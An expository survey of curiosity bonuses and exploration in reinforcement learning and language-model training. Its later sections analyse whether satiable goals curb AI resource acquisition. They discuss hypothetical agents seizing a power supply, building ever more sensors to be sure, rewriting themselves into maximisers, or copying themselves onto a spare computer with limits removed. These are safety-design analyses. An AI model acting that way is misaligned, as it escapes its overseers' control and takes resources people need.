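Language models now learn mathematics and programming by similar trial and error. The model writes several answers to a question, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The reward for each question is satiable, since an answer can't be more than correct. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that exploration comes mainly from chance. The model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more common.

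Random choice produces little variety once the probabilities become lopsided. Researchers measure this variety as *entropy*. If a model has four equally likely ways to continue, its entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39. If training raises one of them to 97% and leaves the others at 1% each, entropy falls to about 0.17. *R^3* (2026) describes how entropy collapses early in training, after which progress stalls. The model puts so much probability on its usual approach that it rarely tries another, even on questions where the usual approach fails.

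A common remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for staying undecided, whether or not it finds anything new. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) uses a capped bonus that shrinks as the model becomes more confident, and reports substantial improvements even when the model gets many attempts at each problem. Allowing many attempts is a good test of variety, because extra attempts don't help a model that keeps giving the same answer.

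Other bonuses are closer to a reward for entering a new room. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists versions that use RND, differences in meaning between answers, or unusual patterns in the model's internal activity. *CDE* (2025) rewards answers that are surprising to the model. It warns that simply adding such a bonus can make training unstable, so it caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward. With a cap of one third, a surprising correct answer could earn up to 1.33 instead of 1. A wrong answer that earns 0 gets no bonus, whether it is nonsense or an original attempt that nearly works.

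*LAD* (2026) points out that many of these methods need extra models or estimates of uncertainty that take a lot of computation. Beating ordinary training is therefore not enough to justify them. Bratman and colleagues' comparison applies here too, since the same computing power could have produced more answers to learn from.

Several alternatives encourage variety without a bonus. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* mentions giving extra weight to correct answers that the model considered unlikely. Designers can also train directly for pass@K, the chance that at least one of K answers is correct. This resembles the ReMax objective. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving each problem. Both score 50% with one attempt, but with eight attempts the first still scores 50% and the second scores 99.6%.

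The timing of exploration also matters. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) finds that a model's uncertainty tends to fall as its answer gets longer. Splitting an answer into several versions early led to better majority votes on a broad multiple-choice test than splitting it late. Another approach is to order the training problems by difficulty, so that random attempts succeed often enough for the model to learn from them. The models that Jiang and colleagues trained over several attempts learned to explore from the task reward alone.

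Language models contain far more knowledge than an Atari agent, yet their outputs still become less varied during training. This is compatible with the conjecture, because an agent in Sorg's sense includes its learning procedure. Training reinforces whatever happened to succeed, without calculating what the model might learn from a different attempt. A larger model trained in the same way has more knowledge but is just as limited in this respect. Researchers could test the conjecture directly by training models of several sizes with and without the same bonus and checking whether the gain from the bonus shrinks as model size increases.

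### A bonus in training and a drive in the finished agent

An agent trained with a curiosity bonus doesn't necessarily want novelty afterwards. Sorg's bird has a drive to explore in the sense that it calculates the bonus at every step and uses it to plan, so removing the bonus would immediately change what it does. In an RND agent, two separate networks compute the bonus, and the training algorithm uses it to adjust the policy. The policy itself doesn't use the bonus, so the designer could delete both networks after training without changing the agent's behavior.

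The policy may still have acquired a habit of exploring. An agent rewarded for entering unfamiliar rooms might seek them out in any building, or it might only have learned routes through the rooms it trained in. The designer would have to test it somewhere new to find out. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) notes that the RND bonus disappears as the second network learns to predict well. Late in training, the policy may therefore be learning almost entirely from the task reward, which could gradually erase the habit.

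Mhammedi and Cohan separate search from policy training more strictly. Their search produces recordings of successful games but no policy. They then train a policy on the game's own score, with no reward for novelty. They start the policy near the end of a recording and move the starting point earlier as the policy improves.

Wayfarer falls somewhere in between. Rewards unrelated to the score train its skills for traveling far, but it learns from the score alone when to use them, so it uses them when it expects points. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it relied on these skills heavily just after reaching a new room and less as the room became familiar.

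A language model likewise receives no entropy bonus when it answers a user's question, although the bonus in training has affected how varied its answers are. Conversely, Yoshida's agents received no bonus in training but learned to try other levers when their food moved. A designer who wants a robot that stops once its needs are met therefore has to check what it does with a full battery, because a robot trained with a bonus for new rooms might stay on its charger, and one trained only to keep its battery full might still wander off.

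## Which curiosity rewards run out and which never do

If a finished robot still calculates a curiosity bonus, as Sorg's bird did, it can settle on its charger only when the bonus has run out or become too small to matter. Most bonuses shrink as things become familiar, but shrinking rewards can add up to an unlimited total. A robot that earns 1 point, then 1/2, then 1/4, halving each time, never gets past 2 points. One that earns 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on, will eventually pass any total, although it needs more than 12,000 rewards to reach 10 points.

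### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has been in a place. On the nth visit it earns

r = 1/√n

which is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. The square root matches the way uncertainty about an average shrinks as samples accumulate. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that some early algorithms with proven guarantees already used a bonus of this form.

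If a robot earns 1/√n points for its nth visit to a square, its total after n visits is about 2√n points, or 18.6 after a hundred visits and 198.5 after ten thousand. The robot has to make about four times as many visits to double its total, but the total has no limit. In a building of 400 squares, a robot that visited them all equally often would have about 39,000 points after a million steps. If the reward is 1/n instead, ten thousand visits to a square earn only 9.8 points, but that total has no limit either. A bonus given only for first visits runs out once the robot has visited every square.

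After those million steps, one more visit to a square adds 0.02 points. That would hardly affect a robot with a steady job that earns 1 point per step. But a satiable task earns nothing more once the robot has completed it. A robot with a full battery will therefore roll to the next square for 0.02 points rather than stay on the charger for none.

### Prediction error and the noisy television

Another common bonus rewards the agent for being wrong. The agent keeps a model that predicts what it will see next, and it earns the squared distance between the prediction and what it sees:

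r = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖²

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this bonus alone, with no reward for scoring. The agents outscored random play on 70% or 75% of 48 Atari games, depending on how they encoded the screen.

In a predictable place, the bonus shrinks as the model learns. If the bonus is 1/n on the nth visit, the agent earns 1 on the first visit and 0.01 on the hundredth, but the total still grows without limit. If the model learns faster and the bonus halves with each visit, the total never exceeds 2.

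The bonus does not shrink when events are random. Suppose the robot watches someone toss a fair coin, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the robot earns 0.25 on every toss. Over ten thousand tosses it collects 2,500 points without learning anything it could use.

Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. Burda and colleagues tested it in a maze of nine rooms, with one reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on this reward alone never found it, while agents with a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, learning became drastically slower, although some agents did learn to reach the goal consistently after long training.

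A model can also keep mispredicting things that aren't random, because it is too simple or can't observe what causes them. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of moving leaves, which would keep an agent curious forever if it tried to predict every pixel. The paper proposes predicting only what the agent can control or what affects the agent. This solves the problem of the leaves, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that it fails when the agent holds the television's remote control.

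Agents can also create surprises for themselves endlessly. When Burda and colleagues had two curious agents play Pong against each other, the rallies became so long that the game emulator broke down and began cycling through background colours.

RND, the bonus that did well on *Montezuma's Revenge*, avoids part of the problem because it depends only on how unfamiliar a screen is, and a television that switches between ten pictures soon becomes familiar. But Lidayan and colleagues note that a bonus unaffected by a few preset pictures can still trap an agent forever in front of a television that always shows new ones.

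### Learning progress

A designer can instead reward the model's improvement:

r = error before learning − error after learning

The robot measures both errors on the same observation. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs* traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991 and to later work by Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer.

Suppose the error is 1/n before the nth visit and 1/(n + 1) after it. The robot earns 0.5 on the first visit, about 0.0001 on the hundredth and about 0.00000001 on the ten-thousandth. The terms cancel as they do in a homeostatic reward, so the total can't exceed the starting error of 1. With 400 such squares, the robot can earn at most 400 points. To earn more, it needs something new to learn.

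This limit holds only if the model doesn't forget. Suppose that learning the second floor raises the robot's error on the first from 0.1 back to 0.6. If the robot loses no points for forgetting, it can earn 0.5 by relearning the first floor, and again after its next trip upstairs. This is the same trick as draining and recharging a battery under a capped step. Bhaskara and Wang (2026) point out in *Curiosity-Critic* that the usual formula depends only on the current observation and gives the agent no reason to protect what its model has already learned.

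Noise can also produce a little reward. Suppose the robot's prediction for the coin moves a tenth of the way towards each result. If it predicts 0.5 and the coin lands heads, the prediction becomes 0.55, and the error on that toss falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The robot earns 0.05 although it can't predict the next toss any better, and it will average 0.05 per toss for as long as it watches.

Bhaskara and Wang compared several bonuses on a 30 by 30 grid. Each square in one half always showed the same picture of 200 black or white pixels. Squares in the other half showed a new random picture on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how badly each agent's model predicted the learnable half, averaged over five runs.

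| Bonus | Error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, applied to the pictures | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| RND, applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Bhaskara and Wang's own bonus | 1.86 |

A model that answered 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agents rewarded for prediction error had learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. RND failed in the same way when it looked at the pictures, because there are 2²⁰⁰ possible pictures and practically every random one is new. Random movement did well partly because the grid had no walls. (Bhaskara and Wang's bonus is the prediction error minus an estimate of the part that will never go away.)

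Learning progress did much better than prediction error as a bonus, but worse than no bonus at all. So a bonus can have a limited total and still be a poor guide to what is worth exploring.

Schmidhuber later generalised the idea to *compression progress*, which rewards an agent for finding a shorter description of everything it has recorded. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show that the total reward can be finite or infinite, depending on the language used for the descriptions. In one of their languages, the best model is always a copy of the whole record, so the agent earns at least one point for replacing its copy after each new observation, without end. In another, the best model is always empty, so the agent earns nothing after the first update. Both languages are contrived, but the first shows that this reward does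 not always run out.

### Information gain

An agent with a list of possible worlds and a probability for each can measure its uncertainty directly. The measure is entropy, here in bits:

H = the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the possible worlds

The reward for *information gain* is the fall in this number:

r = H(before) − H(after)

Suppose the robot knows that the building has one charger, equally likely to be in any of 20 places. Its uncertainty is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. If the first place it checks is empty, 19 remain, and the robot earns 0.07 bits. If the charger is there, the robot earns all 4.32. Whatever order it searches in, it has earned a total of 4.32 bits by the time it knows where the charger is, and there is nothing more to earn.

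Many researchers define the reward as the distance between old and new beliefs, which is never negative. An agent therefore gets a reward when misleading evidence pushes it towards a wrong belief, and another when better evidence pushes it back. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, show that these gains still add up on average, so the expected total can't exceed the starting uncertainty. The average is over the worlds the agent considers possible, weighted by its own probabilities. An agent that gave the real world only a 1% chance could get more than this limit there, though on average at most 100 times the limit.

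A robot that already knows a coin is fair gains no information by flipping it. Caron and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that the reward for information gain falls to zero as the agent learns how its world works. They note that a reward for prediction error has no such guarantee in a noisy world.

But here too, rewards that fade to zero can add up to an unlimited total. If the robot knows nothing about the coin's bias, which could be any number between 0 and 1, it expects to gain 0.28 bits from the first toss, 0.007 from the hundredth and 0.00007 from the ten-thousandth. The total is about 2.7 bits after a hundred tosses and 6 after ten thousand. Sun and colleagues show that it grows like the logarithm of the number of tosses, without limit, because the robot can always learn another decimal place of the bias. If the robot considers only a thousand possible values, it starts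 with at most 10 bits of uncertainty, so its expected total can't exceed 10 bits.

Exact calculations of this kind are too slow for most learning agents, so designers approximate them. One method trains several models and rewards the agent for going where their predictions differ. Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2021), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, measure how much each observation changes a compact internal summary of the situation, which takes less computation than updating beliefs about the whole model. Their agents coped well with random events, but the limit on the exact total isn't guaranteed to hold for an approximation.

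### Rewards for control, and rewards that start afresh

*Empowerment* rewards the agent for being able to influence what happens next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and what it later observes:

r = max I(action; next observation)

Where the robot's possible moves lead to distinct outcomes, this reward is the logarithm of the number of outcomes. On an open floor, four moves lead to four different squares, so the robot earns log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave it where it is, so there are only three outcomes and it earns 1.58 bits. If somebody locks its wheels, it earns 0.

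The robot earns the same 2 bits on its first, hundredth and ten-thousandth visit to the open floor, which adds up to 20,000 bits over 10,000 steps. The bonus is capped at each step, but its total has no limit, even in an empty hall that the robot has known for years. Once the robot has found a spot with plenty of options, the bonus gives it little reason to keep exploring.

Some designers reset the bonus at the start of every episode. Metoyer's novelty bonus worked this way, and Mazzaglia and colleagues name two other methods, RIDE and NGU, that count visits within an episode. If the robot earns 1 point for its first visit each day to each square of its 400-square building, it can earn at most 400 points a day and may have none left to collect by evening. All 400 are available again the next morning, so over a thousand days it can earn 400,000 points by touring a building it learned in the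 first week. The urge is satiable within an episode but recurs as hunger does, although hunger returns because the body has used something up.

### The alarm machine

The bonuses differ in how long they last and in what they lead an agent to learn. Viteri and colleagues test this with an imaginary machine containing an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings.

At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes dark. In play mode, the agent doesn't get the answer, but the display stays on and responds to button presses with digits and random colours. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it can't learn anything from watching it. In both modes, the agent will notice the alarm if it rings.

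The agent thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the alarm never rings, a 1/4 chance that it rings at the first opportunity, a 1/8 chance that it rings at the second, and so on. Its starting uncertainty is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + … = 2 bits

Information gain can therefore bring it 2 bits on average over its lifetime, even though the list of possible delays is infinite.

Several of the other bonuses lead an ideal agent to choose the display:

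- With a bonus for rarely seen observations, based on 1/√n, inspection is a mistake over any lifetime of 64 steps or more. Over 10,000 steps, an agent that inspects can earn at most 202 points, because it sees almost nothing but zeros, while one that plays can earn at least 278.
- With a bonus for surprise, the random colours bring 1 bit each time the display changes. The agent chooses to play whatever its discount factor.
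- With empowerment, the agent earns 1 bit every other step because its buttons determine the digit.

Even a very patient agent makes these choices. But with an infinite lifetime and no discounting, the count bonus no longer separates the two modes, because every policy earns between √n and 4√n points in n steps, so its total is infinite.

An agent that maximises information gain will inspect if its lifetime is finite or its discount factor is below 1. When it inspects, it earns 1 bit from the answer and, on average, another 0.5 at the alarm's first opportunity to ring. In play mode, it has earned 0.81 bits by then. With unlimited time, the playing agent catches up. After ten silent opportunities, it puts the chance that the alarm will still ring at about 1 in 1,000, and its expected total approaches 2 bits, the same as with inspection. The two modes therefore tie over an infinite lifetime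 without discounting, and the agent has no reason to inspect.

The tie is a failure by the worst-case standard of Viteri and colleagues, which requires that an agent's record be able to stand in for the inspection result in every possible world. The playing agent's record never meets this standard, because however long the agent has waited in silence, the alarm could still ring later. On average over its own beliefs, though, the agent ends up almost certain and almost always right, which many designers would accept. Choosing the display under the other bonuses is harder to excuse, because the agent gives up a free answer for a reward that teaches it nothing.

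They also prove that undiscounted information gain can't mislead in this way if the agent considers only finitely many worlds and gives each a nonzero probability. Any policy whose record is strictly more useful than another's then has a strictly higher expected total. The proof works because the worlds' probabilities have a positive minimum, so a small average error means a small error in every world. If every world has at least a 1% chance, for example, an average error of 0.0001 means an error of at most 0.01 in any of them. The alarm machine has no such minimum, since the probabilities keep shrinking for later alarms.

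Even with finitely many worlds, the designer has to choose a suitable measure of information. In another example, an agent can either learn four unknown bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain gives the first option a reward of 4 bits and the second a reward of 3. If the reward is instead the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, the first option earns 1.875 points and the second earns 3, so the agent gets a larger reward for learning less.

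These calculations assume a perfect maximiser that can't change its mode once it has chosen, which is an unusually harsh condition. An agent that could inspect the machine later would lose less by playing first.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

A *knowledge-seeking agent* acts only to learn about its world. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring introduced an early version in 2011 that looked for observations it couldn't predict. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau said that the agent worked only in deterministic worlds and that in other worlds it might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

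In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter replaced surprise with information gain. Their agent considers every world that a computer could simulate, including random ones, and doesn't count noise as information. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the two goals coincide when the world is deterministic. An agent there can be surprised only by something it didn't know.

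The newer agent also avoids inescapable traps, unlike the agents that Cohen and colleagues studied, which have to try everything and eventually destroy themselves. A knowledge-seeker trapped in an empty pit could learn nothing more, so it has a reason to stay out.

Orseau and colleagues also prove that the agent learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. Viteri and colleagues add that this covers only actions the agent could still take from its current position. An agent that chose to learn three of the four bits can correctly predict the result of every action still open to it without ever learning the fourth.

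Whether this agent's curiosity can ever be satisfied depends on its prior. If the prior covers a finite list of worlds, the agent's total reward is limited, like that of the robot looking for the charger. But Orseau and colleagues are mainly interested in a prior based on Ray Solomonoff's, which gives a world less weight when the shortest program that produces it is longer. In its standard form, this prior spreads so much weight over long programs that its entropy is infinite. The agent's starting uncertainty therefore sets no limit on its total reward, and there are always hypotheses left to test. For example, however long the agent has observed emeralds, it may never be able to rule out that they will turn blue the following week.

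### Active inference and the dark room

Information gain also appears in *active inference*, a theory of behaviour by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues. It grew out of the idea that living things act to keep their observations unsurprising, given their model of the world. Critics objected that an animal acting this way should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing in the room would surprise it. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes this dark-room problem as a risk to survival, since other places may be more surprising but better for the animal.

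Part of the reply concerns the quantity that the agent minimises when it chooses actions, its *expected free energy*. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) rearranges this quantity into two parts, so that the agent in effect picks the action with the highest

expected value + expected information gain

Value is the logarithm of an observation's probability under the agent's preferences. An animal that expects to be fed is surprised to be starving, even in a quiet room. Suppose a robot in an empty dark room scores −3 for value and 0 for information. An unexplored corridor also scores −3 for value but offers 2 bits of information, for a total of −1, so the robot leaves.

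*Sophisticated Inference* (2020) explains that when an agent has no preferences, the formula reduces to information gain alone, so the agent seeks only knowledge. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) finds that the information term brings the agent closer to the ideal planner that foresees its own learning. But the term measures only the amount of information, so a bit about the colour of a door counts as much as a bit about the charger.

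The reply doesn't cover every version of the theory. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) shows that minimising expected free energy can differ from seeking information when outcomes are partly random, because the agent then prefers observations that are predictable as well as informative. In *Free Energy Projective Simulation*, the usual formula would even lead a wandering agent to choose whatever it expected to learn least from. The designers fixed this by giving the information term a positive weight, so exploration there was their choice and did not follow from the theory.

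An agent of this kind can be satisfied if its starting uncertainty is finite. The value term can't exceed zero, since no probability exceeds 1, and the information term runs out. Once the agent has nothing left to learn, it goes wherever its preferences are best met and stays there, which is acceptable even if that place is a dark room with a charger.

### Which kinds of curiosity can be satisfied

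In the table of examples, a finite world has a fixed number of places and facts, while an unlimited world always has more to discover. The last row uses visit counts from within a single episode.

| Bonus | 1st visit | 100th visit | 10,000th visit | Lifetime total, finite world | Lifetime total, unlimited world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First visit only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 per place | No limit |
| Visit count, 1/√n | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | No limit, about 2√n per place | No limit |
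| Prediction error, learnable place | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | Limited only if the model learns fast enough | No limit |
| Prediction error, fair coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | No limit | No limit |
| Learning progress | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | The starting error, barring noise and forgetting | No limit |
| Information gain, an even yes-or-no question | 1 | 0 | 0 | The starting uncertainty | Limited only if the starting uncertainty is finite |
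| Information gain, coin of unknown bias | 0.28 | 0.007 | 0.00007 | No limit, grows like log n | No limit |
| Empowerment, open floor | 2 | 2 | 2 | No limit | No limit |
| First visit in each episode | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 per place in every episode, so no limit | No limit |

Only three of these forms of curiosity are fully satiable, and only under certain conditions. A bonus for first visits runs out once the robot has been everywhere. Learning progress runs out when the model can't improve any further, as long as the model retains what it has learned and noise doesn't count as progress. Information gain runs out if the agent started with finite uncertainty, and it is the only one of the three that can have a limit when there are infinitely many possibilities.

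Even these limits disappear if the world keeps changing. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that the charger is moved to one of the other 19 places. A robot that knew the charger's position yesterday starts today with 0.12 bits of new uncertainty, so it can earn about 45 bits a year by checking daily, for as long as it runs. This recurring appetite is small, and it is useful because the robot needs to know where the charger is.

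In practice, a robot stops once its bonus no longer exceeds the penalty for moving, even if the bonus is still above zero. If every move subtracts 0.01 points, a robot with the 1/√n bonus stops once it has visited each square about 10,000 times, which takes 4 million moves in a building of 400 squares. A robot rewarded for learning progress, as in the table, stops after ten visits per square, or 4,000 moves. A penalty that small would never stop a robot that earns 0.25 for each coin toss or 2 for standing in an open hall.

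## Whether seeking grows into acquiring resources

A robot that rolls around an empty hall forever does little harm. It becomes dangerous if it can get more of what it seeks by taking things, such as spare batteries, better cameras or the computers in the next office. An agent could want such things because it is never quite sure that it has met its goal, or because it is curious about questions that need ever larger instruments to answer.

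### Why a limited goal looks safer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that some means are useful for almost any goal. An agent with more money, energy and computing power is more likely to succeed, whether its goal is to cure a disease or count grains of sand. Alignment researchers call this *instrumental convergence*, and many of them expect it to bring capable agents into conflict with people, who need the same resources.

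A satiable goal reduces what the agent can gain from such a conflict. Suppose the robot gets enough charge on 99.9% of days. Seizing the building's power supply would guarantee its charge, but if it tried and failed, people would scrap it. Since success would add only the remaining 0.1% of days, the robot should try only if its chance of success is above 99.9%. A robot that wants as much charge as possible, and could get a thousand times more by seizing the supply, should try at any chance above about 0.1%.

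In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, David Thorstad disputes the use of instrumental convergence in arguments that AI will seek power. The usual claim is that certain means would raise an agent's chances of success. Both robots would be more likely to get their charge if they controlled the power supply, but only one would gain enough from that control to justify a serious risk.

A second argument for satiable goals is that when an agent has several, securing one takes time away from the others. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) points out that a system can do harm even with a narrow, well-chosen goal if it can't balance that goal against others. Animals have had to balance feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating for some five hundred million years.

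### The doubt that remains

Bostrom doubted that a modest target would be enough to stop an agent from acquiring resources. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of part of his book, gives the example of an agent that wants only ten paperclips. Like the agent that wanted one car to be red, it can always try to become more certain that it has succeeded, so it could keep building better sensors and computers long after it has made the tenth paperclip.

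There is a limit to how much this extra certainty is worth. If p is the probability that the agent has met its goal and U is the value of meeting it, then all further checking and safeguarding can gain at most

(1 − p) × U

Suppose a full battery is worth 20 points to the robot, and it is 99% sure that its gauge is right. It can gain at most another 0.2 points. Suppose also that each check, including the repair of any fault it finds, cuts the remaining doubt by 90%.

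| Check | Doubt before | Doubt after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0018 |

If each check uses charge worth 0.01 points, the robot stops after two checks. Even if the full battery were worth 20 million points, the robot would stop after eight.

If checking uses up nothing it cares about, however, the robot never has a reason to stop. An agent that cares only about paperclips loses nothing it values by covering a forest with computers to do more checking, however much everyone else values the forest. So the formula is reassuring about an agent that must give up something it values in order to check, but not about a powerful agent that doesn't have to.

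Bostrom mentions that the agent may have hallucinated making the paperclips. Recounting won't settle that if the agent's memory is at fault, so it would need new equipment. That would probably take more resources than a recount, so a modest penalty on resource use would stop the agent sooner. But many goals last a long time, and these give an agent more reason to acquire resources. A robot that wants to be charged every day for the next ten years can't be 99% sure that it will be, since the building may close or its owner may buy a newer robot. If it puts the chance of such a mishap at 30%, it stands to gain 30% of the goal's whole value by getting control of the building.

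A deadline helps with both. A robot that has to be charged by six o'clock, and doesn't care what happens afterwards, has nothing to gain by acting after six. *Superintelligence 12* likewise notes that long-term investment in infrastructure is less valuable to agents with short time horizons or goals that take few resources to fulfil. An instruction to finish "as soon as possible" doesn't set a deadline of this kind, because the agent could still keep checking long afterwards that it had succeeded.

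### Whether a satisficer would stay one

A designer can also tell the agent to tolerate some doubt. In a bandit problem, this let an agent stop exploring after a finite number of pulls. Similarly, the robot could stop checking once it was 95% sure.

Stuart Armstrong argued in 2011, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, that this is less safe than it sounds. His satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. If every paperclip counts as 1 and the level is 9, the agent can stop when it is 90% sure of having made ten. But an agent that can rewrite its own program has another way to get there, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

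E(U, if the agent maximises) ≥ E(U, if the agent satisfices)

If an agent would reach its target number of paperclips as a satisficer, it would also do so as a maximiser. If the plan for making paperclips is complicated and rewriting itself as a maximiser is simple, the rewrite is the easier way to reach the target. Armstrong concludes that designers should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers unless they very carefully rule out every version of this rewrite.

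The title overstates the argument. A satisficer whose present plan already reaches its target level has no reason to prefer rewriting its own code. It is indifferent between the two, so what it does depends on how it breaks ties. A robot that takes the first adequate plan it thinks of will roll to the charger, because it will think of that long before it thinks of rewriting its code. An agent that is better at programming than at anything else may well think of the rewrite first.

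There are also cases where only the rewrite will do. A commenter called BruceyB described a satisficer with a target of 9 on a game show. It wins 8 paperclips if it loses a coin toss. If it wins the toss, the host offers it 9, and if it turns those down, it gets 10. As a satisficer, it knows that it would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects

½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

which is below its target. As a maximiser it would hold out for the 10 and expect 9, so it has to become a maximiser to be satisfied. An agent that could commit itself in advance to refusing the 9 wouldn't need to change its program, but on this show it would behave exactly like a maximiser anyway.

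Other commenters objected that Armstrong should have capped the number of paperclips instead of the expected number. His agent would be satisfied with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of getting 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is 10. An agent that counts any number above 9 as 9 would assign that gamble almost no value and make 9 paperclips instead. It also gains nothing by turning into an agent that wants more than 9.

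Armstrong replied that this second agent is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and both sides more or less agreed that the rest was a matter of words. But the two agents do behave differently. The agent with capped paperclips has no reason to want a hundred, but it does want to be more certain that it has nine, which is Bostrom's problem. Armstrong's agent tolerates that uncertainty but has no objection to becoming an agent that doesn't. A designer who redefines "enough" to avoid one of these problems is likely to run into the other.

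The satisficer could also build a helper instead of changing itself. Suppose the robot stops after two checks because each one uses charge, and somebody leaves it alone with a spare computer. It could install a copy of its program there, with the penalty for using charge removed. This would take a small, one-time effort, and the robot would count it as an improvement. The copy would keep checking after the robot had gone back to its charger.

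### Penalties for having too much

One reply is to give the agent a set point, so that excess is bad for it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) takes this idea from the body, where too much of something good harms what the organism was trying to secure.

Losing points for exceeding a set point gives an agent a reason not to become a maximiser of paperclips or charge. The robot with a set point of 30 units would lose 10 points by ending up at 50, so a successor that always sought more would serve it badly. Armstrong's satisficer lacked this reason and was restrained only by its indifference to getting more.

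The penalty doesn't remove the incentive to reduce uncertainty, though. A robot with a target of exactly 30 units may be unsure whether it has 29 or 31, and a more accurate gauge would help in either case. If any level between 20 and 40 is acceptable, the robot can ignore small errors, but it may still see a one-in-a-million chance that the gauge is broken. It will stop checking only if checking has a drawback. Having several needs can create one, because a robot that spends all day testing its gauge will let its motor overheat. This works as long as the robot is roughly as limited as an animal, but an agent that can run a thousand copies of itself can check the gauge and cool the motor at the same time.

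Pihlakas and Kuriakose distinguish between needs of this kind and instruments such as money, which people can store up with no natural point of excess. They recommend diminishing returns for instruments, so that each further unit is worth less than the last. This slows the agent down and spreads its efforts, but doesn't make it stop acquiring more. If the value of wealth is its logarithm, going from one million to two million adds as much value as going from one to two.

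### Aiming at an average

A more radical proposal comes from SatisfIA, a project of Jobst Heitzig and colleagues on "aspiration-based" agents. Their agents don't maximise any function of how the world turns out. In the simplest version, the designer names a number and the agent has to make the expected total equal it, so an expected total above the number is as much a failure as one below it. A satisficer would accept any total at or above the number and so might still maximise.

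SatisfIA's example is a shopping trip. The agent can stay at home and get no apples. It can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets it there before closing time two times in three. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Before setting out, it works out the lowest and highest average that each choice allows:

| Choice | Lowest average | Highest average |
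|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Public transport | 2 | 4 |
| Walk | 3 | 6 |

The agent can therefore reach any target from 0 to 6 apples on average. Suppose the target is 1 apple. Staying at home yields too few and walking yields too many, so the agent can walk and buy one pack with probability 1/3, and otherwise stay at home. It then gets 1 apple on average.

The agent also has to adjust its target as events unfold. Suppose it aims for 3 apples and takes public transport. Three is halfway between the lowest and highest averages for that choice, so the agent aims for the halfway point in whatever situation follows. If it gets to the market, its new target is halfway between 3 and 6, or 4.5 apples, and it tosses a coin between one pack and two. If it arrives too late, its target becomes 0, the only possible total. The average over both outcomes is 2/3 × 4.5, or 3 apples. SatisfIA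 proves that this procedure always meets a feasible target if the agent's model predicts the world correctly.

An agent that accepts failing to get apples is very different from the one Bostrom describes. Its target can also be a probability, such as a 95% chance of success. If more checking would raise the chance to 99.9%, the agent has a reason not to check, because that would overshoot its target. A designer who finds this perverse can give the agent a range to aim for.

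An agent can hit its target on average and still behave badly. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent whose task is to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the expected temperature was exactly right. The designers therefore have the agent pick less extreme actions. They point out that usually only one or a few policies achieve the maximum, whereas a great many hit a moderate target, so the agent can choose one that causes little disturbance or whose results vary little.

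Two of SatisfIA's assumptions limit how far its results apply to existing systems. The decision procedure has to be written by hand and kept separate from anything the agent learns, which rules out agents that consist of one large neural network. The agent also starts, for now, with a fixed and sufficiently good model of the world. The proof therefore covers a planner that has no reason to explore and none of the doubt about its model that drives Bostrom's paperclip maker. The project has not yet tested an agent that has to find things out.

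### Language models with a level to keep

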